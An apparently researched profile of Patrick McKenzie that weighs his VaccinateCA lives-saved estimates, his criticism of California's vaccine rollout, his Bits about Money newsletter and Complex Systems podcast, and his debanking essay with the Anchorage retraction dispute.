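McKenzie writes in the essay that VaccinateCA helped healthcare providers save "many thousands of lives", but on his podcast he says "a few thousand". Both figures depend on the dose-day, which is one dose given one day earlier than it otherwise would have been. He estimates that, early in the vaccination campaign, every 10,000 dose-days saved a life.

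At that rate, saving 3,000 lives takes 30 million dose-days. VaccinateCA would have reached that total by bringing three million doses forward by ten days each, for example. The California Department of Public Health counted just over 33 million doses given in the state by 12 May, so giving all of them slightly less than a day sooner would also add up to 30 million dose-days.

Cases like San Bernardino could not have added up to 30 million dose-days. Even if the 500 doses there would otherwise have sat in freezers for a month, releasing them gained 15,000 dose-days, or one and a half lives. Most of the total would have to come through Google. McKenzie believes the partnership gained "many millions of dose-days", but offers no measurement, and says Google is reluctant to publish how many people found a vaccine through his data.

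In April 2021, McKenzie wrote that hundreds of thousands of VaccinateCA's users had been vaccinated, and he later said that millions of people had probably relied on its data. These figures don't show how much the site sped up vaccination overall. It did so only when doses would otherwise have gone unused. If a pharmacy would have given the same dose to somebody else that afternoon, the site only changed who received it.

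Many doses apparently went unused in January, but VaccinateCA was then making only a few hundred calls a day. Supply was the main limit through much of the spring. ABC10 reported in April that most Californians had been unable to get appointments "until very recently". Spare doses were available again by late April, when VaccinateCA was expanding across the country, but each dose-day was worth less by then. McKenzie wrote that month that most of the American lives the campaign would save had already been saved.

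McKenzie accepts that his rate of dose-days per life saved was a rough one for the early months and depended heavily on who was getting the doses, because the risk of death rose with age. By his figures, an 85-year-old was about 350 times as likely to die of Covid as an 18-year-old, and a 55-year-old about 25 times as likely. If 10,000 dose-days save a life among 85-year-olds, saving one among 55-year-olds takes about 140,000.

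An estimate of a few hundred lives saved is easier to defend. If 300,000 doses reached people ten days sooner at the early rate, they would have saved about 300 lives. This still assumes a time saving that nobody measured, but it doesn't require VaccinateCA to have sped up a large part of the state's vaccinations. Even 100 lives would have been a remarkable return on $1.13 million, at $11,300 each.

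### The argument over California's rollout

McKenzie blames the slow start on government, and his complaint about software is the best supported. California's official booking site, My Turn, opened in late January and cost more than $50 million in 2021, by his figures. He says it could not show available appointments until early March. Piedmont Exedra's news report *State's 'MyTurn' website bypassed for most vaccine appointments* (2021) found in April that the site still left out doses the federal government sent to pharmacies, and that several healthcare providers had not joined. State health leaders had been urging patience, describing My Turn as a work in progress and only one way to book. Darrel Ng, a spokesman for the state's vaccine task force, said it had made great progress in making the site the "Front Door" for people seeking a vaccine.

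McKenzie also objects to how the state rationed vaccine. It put people into priority tiers, and he says lobbying shaped the order. Teachers came before younger adults whose disabilities would probably make Covid deadly, although most schools were closed. On 28 December 2020 Newsom warned that people who skipped the line would lose their licences, which in practice meant doctors and pharmacists who vaccinated out of turn. McKenzie says this made them afraid to use their judgement. Callers heard from pharmacists who had doses and no takers but would not vaccinate the next tier without permission. Some threw away the rest of an open vial at the end of the day, though McKenzie doubts this waste added much to the shortage.

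McKenzie is angriest about residency limits, which reserved some clinics for people from one county or a few postcodes. The state sent twice as many doses per eligible person to neighbourhoods with poor health, and used the limits to stop outsiders from taking them. Staff asked everyone for proof of address. People who moved often or had no current identity card were the least likely to have it, so clinics turned away some of the people the limits were meant to help. McKenzie believes officials used addresses as a substitute for race, which the law did not let them consider. Part of his evidence is what he heard in meetings, which outsiders cannot check.

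Newsom said that restricting a vaccination site at the Oakland Coliseum to residents of nearby areas would give underserved communities fair access. McKenzie accepts that people from elsewhere might otherwise have taken the doses, since many were willing to drive across the state for one. Officials had a similar worry about his own project. One told the team in January that a map would do little for people without smartphones, and that a wrong entry could send an elderly person or a worker with little time off on a wasted trip. Five days later the same official wrote back, impressed, and offered to help.

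McKenzie compares residency limits to a supermarket that forbids customers to change queues. If people can move to an idle till, everyone gets out sooner, including those who stay where they are. The comparison fits places where doses were sitting unused, and residency limits did the most harm there. The case for the limits was strongest where vaccine was short, because letting people go elsewhere mostly changed who was vaccinated first.

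It is hard to tell how often each was true. McKenzie takes the 27% figure to mean that the other 73% of doses were still in freezers, but he also says officials often didn't know where their vaccine was, so the figure may be unreliable. The California Health Care Foundation (2021) found in February that the state ranked 37th in doses given per person, and attributed the slow start to "varied and complex reasons".

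Some people still had trouble getting vaccinated after supply increased. On 28 April, when several large counties were advertising walk-in clinics, Har (2021) interviewed Aaron Roland, a family doctor near San Francisco who had been lobbying for doses. More than 200 of his patients, many of them poor, elderly or immigrants, had asked when he could vaccinate them. A 67-year-old patient had gone to a Safeway that advertised vaccine, but was told to sign up online, which he found difficult. Help with booking, or a dose at his own doctor's office, would have been more useful to him than a map.

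California tried to provide that kind of help too. *Trusted Messengers at the Heart of the Vaccinate ALL 58 Campaign*, published by OCPSC, the state office responsible for outreach, includes a community group's claim that it helped run 400 mobile clinics that vaccinated more than 50,000 people. But the campaign's evaluators could not measure its overall effect because they had no control groups (OCPSC, 2024). McKenzie strongly suspects that the state's equity policies led to deaths even among the people they favoured, and says it would be interesting to go back and check.

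## Bits about Money and Complex Systems

McKenzie now writes a newsletter, Bits about Money, and hosts a podcast, Complex Systems. The newsletter covers financial infrastructure, the systems, contracts and rules that banks, card networks and payment companies use to move money. The podcast covers that and almost any other kind of infrastructure.

McKenzie started Bits about Money while working at Stripe and had written about 30 issues by January 2023, when he left and began selling memberships. In *BAM is now reader-supported*, he planned 20 to 26 issues for that year. He seems to have managed about 14, since he counted 53 issues by the end of 2024, including nine from 2024, in *Bits about Money yearly recap and plans* (McKenzie, 2025). He planned about 12 for 2025, and his homepage describes the newsletter as "monthly-ish". Issues usually run from 2,000 to 8,000 words.

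McKenzie treated 2023 and 2024 as a partial sabbatical, during which he moved from Tokyo to Chicago. He launched the podcast Complex Systems in July 2024 and releases an episode most Thursdays. An earlier podcast of his produced 16 episodes in four years, according to *Retrospective on 2024, with Sammy Cottrell*. Complex Systems had 26 by the end of 2024 and added almost 50 in 2025. He gives much of the credit to his producer, Sammy Cottrell, who finds about half the guests.

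### Who pays for it

Every issue of the newsletter is free to read. A membership costs $15 a month or $165 a year, and a "Charge More" membership, identical except for the price, costs $500 a year. In January 2023, McKenzie (2023), in *BAM's Early Adopter discount ends soon*, thanked several hundred paying members and 20,000 readers in all, so only a few per cent were paying. Two years later he still put the number of members in the hundreds. Five hundred members on the standard annual plan would bring in $82,500 a year.

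McKenzie accepts that he would probably earn more if he charged for access to the newsletter, but he wants students and regulators to read it. He thinks his work reaches more people in Washington when a congressional aide can open a link without a subscription. He also likes that AI companies train their models on the public web, because people who ask a chatbot about banking may then get an answer informed by his writing.

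Advertisers pay for the podcast. In *On editorial standards and independence*, McKenzie says that they have no influence on what he covers and that he marks their messages clearly. One advertiser, Mercury, provides accounts to startups, so a company in the industry he writes about helps fund him. His connection to the podcast's producer is more awkward. Through acquisitions, the producer is now Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in cryptocurrency. McKenzie disputed claims by the firm's co-founder in his longest essay. He says the firm has no control over the content and that they disagree about cryptocurrency.

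McKenzie discloses his advisory role at Stripe in his author biography, on the podcast's website and in individual essays and episodes, usually adding that Stripe doesn't necessarily endorse his views. He doesn't say in these disclosures what the role involves or pays. When he wrote about Libra, Facebook's abandoned digital currency, he noted that Stripe had once belonged to the group behind it and said he would use no inside knowledge.

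### How he makes the podcast

Most episodes are interviews with people who have worked on the system under discussion. In others, McKenzie reads one of his essays aloud and comments as he goes. McKenzie says in *2025 in review, with Sammy Cottrell* that his reading of the 2012 salary negotiation essay was the most popular episode of 2025.

McKenzie publishes a transcript of every episode. He says that he and his staff edit the conversation into good written English, using AI tools and corrections by hand. He then adds sources, corrections and second thoughts in square brackets. Reviewing the transcript takes about half his effort on each episode. The transcripts make the show easier to check than most podcasts, but the wording may not be exactly what a guest said, and guests have not necessarily agreed to anything in the bracketed notes.

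### Why banks close accounts

In late 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued on Joe Rogan's podcast and elsewhere that the government had been using banks to cut off cryptocurrency companies and their founders. McKenzie replied that December with a 24,000-word essay, *Debanking (and Debunking?)*. A bank debanks customers when it closes their accounts, or refuses to open them, against their wishes. McKenzie thinks the word "debanking" covers too much, because losing an account you have relied on for years is far more disruptive than failing to get a new one.

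McKenzie says the great majority of people who lose a bank account do so because of credit risk or cost, though he gives no breakdown. For example, they overdraw repeatedly and look unlikely to pay the fees, or they take up too much staff time. Banks have closed McKenzie's own accounts for more technical reasons. One noticed that he was receiving two transfers a day, learned that they came from his software sales, and gave him 30 days to move the business elsewhere. The bank had never set up the checks it needed to serve small companies, though it had no objection to his business. Another closed his retirement account after he looked at it from Japan, probably because its investment arm had no licence there.

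A business can also expose a bank to large losses without borrowing anything. McKenzie's example is Voyager Digital, a publicly traded cryptocurrency platform that banked with Metropolitan Commercial. When Voyager went bankrupt, customers who had sent it money and received nothing complained to their own banks, which reversed the transfers. Voyager couldn't return the money, so the loss fell on Metropolitan.

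McKenzie estimates a bank's exposure by multiplying the average daily payment volume by the number of days customers have to dispute a payment and by the share they are likely to dispute. If a platform takes in $1 million a day, and customers have 60 days to dispute payments and dispute 20% of the money, the bank could lose $12 million. That may be far more than it has ever earned from the account.

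### Why they don't explain

Banks must also write policies against money laundering and follow them. These policies nearly always class businesses that transmit money or sell money orders as high-risk, including corner shops that do so as a sideline. A bank can accept such a customer if it does extra checks, but the checks cost more than a corner shop's account brings in. So most banks turn these businesses away, even if they don't suspect the owner of anything.

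Other closures begin when a computer flags an unusual transaction. An analyst looks at it briefly and, if it still seems odd, writes a Suspicious Activity Report of two or three pages. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a federal agency that keeps a database for law enforcement. McKenzie puts the total at about 4 million reports a year and FinCEN's staff at about 300. Each employee would have to read more than 50 reports every working day to keep up, and he says nobody reads most of them.

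The reports still affect customers, because they take up the bank's time and make the account look risky. At many banks, a second report on an ordinary customer is enough to raise serious doubts about keeping the account. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer that a report exists. Banks also keep the information from most of their branch and call-centre staff, in case someone reveals it by accident. The customer gets a letter about a "business decision" and then speaks to an employee who doesn't know the reason.

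This explanation covers much of what cryptocurrency founders complain about, including losing their personal bank accounts. McKenzie says that cryptocurrency companies have often moved money through executives' and employees' personal accounts. He cites Tether, which issues a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the failed exchange FTX. A bank that knows this history may close a founder's personal account without evidence against that founder.

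### Did regulators cut off cryptocurrency?

McKenzie agrees with Andreessen that American officials have used banks in this way before. Under President Obama, the Justice Department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pressed banks to drop payday lenders, in a campaign called Operation Choke Point. The FDIC's list of risky businesses had 30 entries and included fireworks sellers. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. But three of the agency's six regional directors told the inspector general they understood that Washington wanted payday lending discouraged, and McKenzie thinks the officials' own emails settle the matter.

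He also accepts that politicians put improper pressure on Libra's backers. In 2019 two senators warned those companies that regulators would scrutinise all their payment business if they went ahead. He accepts too that a democracy can debank people for their politics, as Canada did when it froze more than 200 accounts during the truckers' protests against pandemic restrictions. But he rejects the claim that American banks routinely do this to conservatives.

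The dispute over cryptocurrency is largely about Silvergate, a small Californian bank that let cryptocurrency companies pay one another in dollars at any hour. For about 15 months, its software for detecting money laundering did not monitor these payments, which totaled more than $1 trillion. FTX was its largest customer. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers withdrew about 70% of Silvergate's deposits, and the bank announced the following March that it would close.

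Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, reported that regulators had privately told banks to keep cryptocurrency companies below 15% of their deposits. Under that limit, Silvergate would have needed between five and six dollars in deposits from other customers for every dollar it kept from cryptocurrency companies. McKenzie agrees that it had no way to raise those deposits. But he thinks the bank would probably have closed anyway, because its customers had lost confidence in it and its main attraction was that everyone in the industry had an account there.

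A former Silvergate executive said that regulators had raised no objections until that November. McKenzie points to court documents showing that the Federal Reserve had ordered the bank to fix its money-laundering controls that April. This makes a sudden political attack less likely, though McKenzie acknowledges that there was some pressure on other banks. Metropolitan cited commercial and regulatory reasons for leaving the business.

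McKenzie argues persuasively that a bank could have refused these companies without being told to. It is much harder to know how many banks would have accepted them if regulators had stayed neutral, because banks and their supervisors talk in confidence. The FDIC resisted releasing its 2022 letters asking banks to pause cryptocurrency products, and it blacked out much of the text when it did. McKenzie regards those letters as ordinary supervision of new products, but somebody selling the products may have seen little difference between a long pause and a ban.

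McKenzie's own proposal would help ordinary customers as well as founders. He suggests making banks go through far more paperwork and delay before closing an account, as a landlord must before evicting a tenant. He admits that banks would then open fewer accounts for people they had doubts about.

### The retraction request

Anchorage Digital holds cryptocurrency for other institutions. On 5 February 2025 its chief executive, Nathan McCauley, told the Senate Banking Committee about the company's trouble with banks. The next day he asked McKenzie to retract the essay. McKenzie's company, Kalzumeus Software, refused in a long reply that quoted McCauley's objections in full.

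McCauley said that Silvergate had been solvent and that regulators do not close banks over findings about money-laundering controls. McKenzie correctly replied that he had never called Silvergate insolvent; he had written that it closed voluntarily and in a mostly orderly way. He then listed five banks that had closed after money-laundering cases. The list shows that such closures can happen, but it is a weaker answer to McCauley than it looks, because three of the banks were European and insiders had also committed a large fraud at one of the two American ones.

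McCauley also complained that McKenzie had left out important official statements, chiefly a January 2023 joint warning from three federal regulators that some cryptocurrency business was very unlikely to be compatible with safe banking. McKenzie replied that he had linked to the warning. He had, but he gave it only a few lines in a very long essay, and his reply did not discuss two of the other documents McCauley named. McCauley's complaint about emphasis was reasonable, but it did not justify a retraction.

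Finally, he objected that McKenzie had missed the point, because companies like his had been unable to get bank accounts at all. Anchorage's bank had dropped it in June 2023 with 30 days' notice, and more than 40 others turned it down over seven months. McKenzie believed this but noted that Anchorage eventually found a bank. He thought the obvious explanation for the refusals was that a competitor, Prime Trust, had collapsed the same month Anchorage's bank dropped it, after losing customers' assets and concealing the loss.

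McKenzie's most damaging evidence came from a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. McCauley had told the senators that "we always followed all the rules and regulations", but in 2022 he and Anchorage's bank had signed an order in which the regulator found the bank's money-laundering controls inadequate. Other banks had good reason to take that finding into account, whatever their regulators were telling them.

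McKenzie also released a rap about the affair, with his own lyrics and an AI-generated voice. McKenzie says McCauley later praised the reply in public without admitting that the request had been a mistake.

McKenzie's record as a critic of cryptocurrency is more mixed than the exchange with McCauley might suggest. He says he privately warned people not to get too close to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and put the chance that Bankman-Fried would go to prison at 5%. He believed that Bankman-Fried was handling money for Tether. But he also considered him one of the most competent people in the industry, and admits he "totally missed the massive fraud". A court has since convicted Bankman-Fried. McKenzie had noticed a danger that many others ignored, but he still thought prison very unlikely, and his own account is the only evidence that he gave the warning.

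### Work in 2025 and 2026

McKenzie usually explains how things work and leaves breaking news to reporters. He made an exception after February 2024, when New York magazine published a writer's account of withdrawing $50,000 from her bank and losing it to a scammer. She said the bank had asked her very few questions. McKenzie doubted that and sent Cottrell to visit Bank of America branches in Brooklyn. Slow responses to their requests for public records delayed the article until early 2025. McKenzie says the article sold few memberships and that he was glad not to be an investigative journalist.

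The Bank of England invited McKenzie to speak in 2025, and he discussed dollar-pegged tokens and the risk of many banks failing together because they depend on the same software. He had written about an example the year before, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks across the United States. In the months around the end of 2025, he covered deposit insurance, gift-card fraud and drug trial records on the podcast. Other episodes that year covered airline reward schemes and the electricity supply of data centres.

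He also returned to programming, using AI tools. Every January, some newsletter members' cards fail when their annual payment is due. Emailing each of them a link to update the card meant combining information from four computer systems. McKenzie expected this to take one to three days, so he kept putting it off. In January 2026 he gave a short description of the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It found the code it had written for him a few weeks earlier to send renewal reminders, then produced 809 new lines in under five minutes. He checked the list of recipients before sending any emails. *Claude Code makes several thousand dollars in 30 minutes, with Patrick McKenzie* gives the result in its title. At $165 each, $3,000 would be about 18 memberships, and some of those readers might have updated their cards anyway. McKenzie published part of the code in *Bits about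 Money subscription management logic* (patio11, 2026) but advised against reusing it because it was so specific to his business.

Later in 2026 he interviewed Garrison Lovely, a journalist whose book argues that the public can and should stop AI companies from making human workers obsolete. McKenzie was not convinced that AI is a machine for producing labour, but he warned sceptics not to bet that it would come to nothing. In his notes to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he puts his worry about human extinction from AI at "slightly more than zero" and says that this justifies spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the risk. The two also discussed what happens to surveillance when AI can read documents for almost nothing. Immigration agents already search FinCEN's database about a million times a year. Nobody has read most of the reports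 in it, which has given the people named in them some accidental privacy, but an AI system could read them all.
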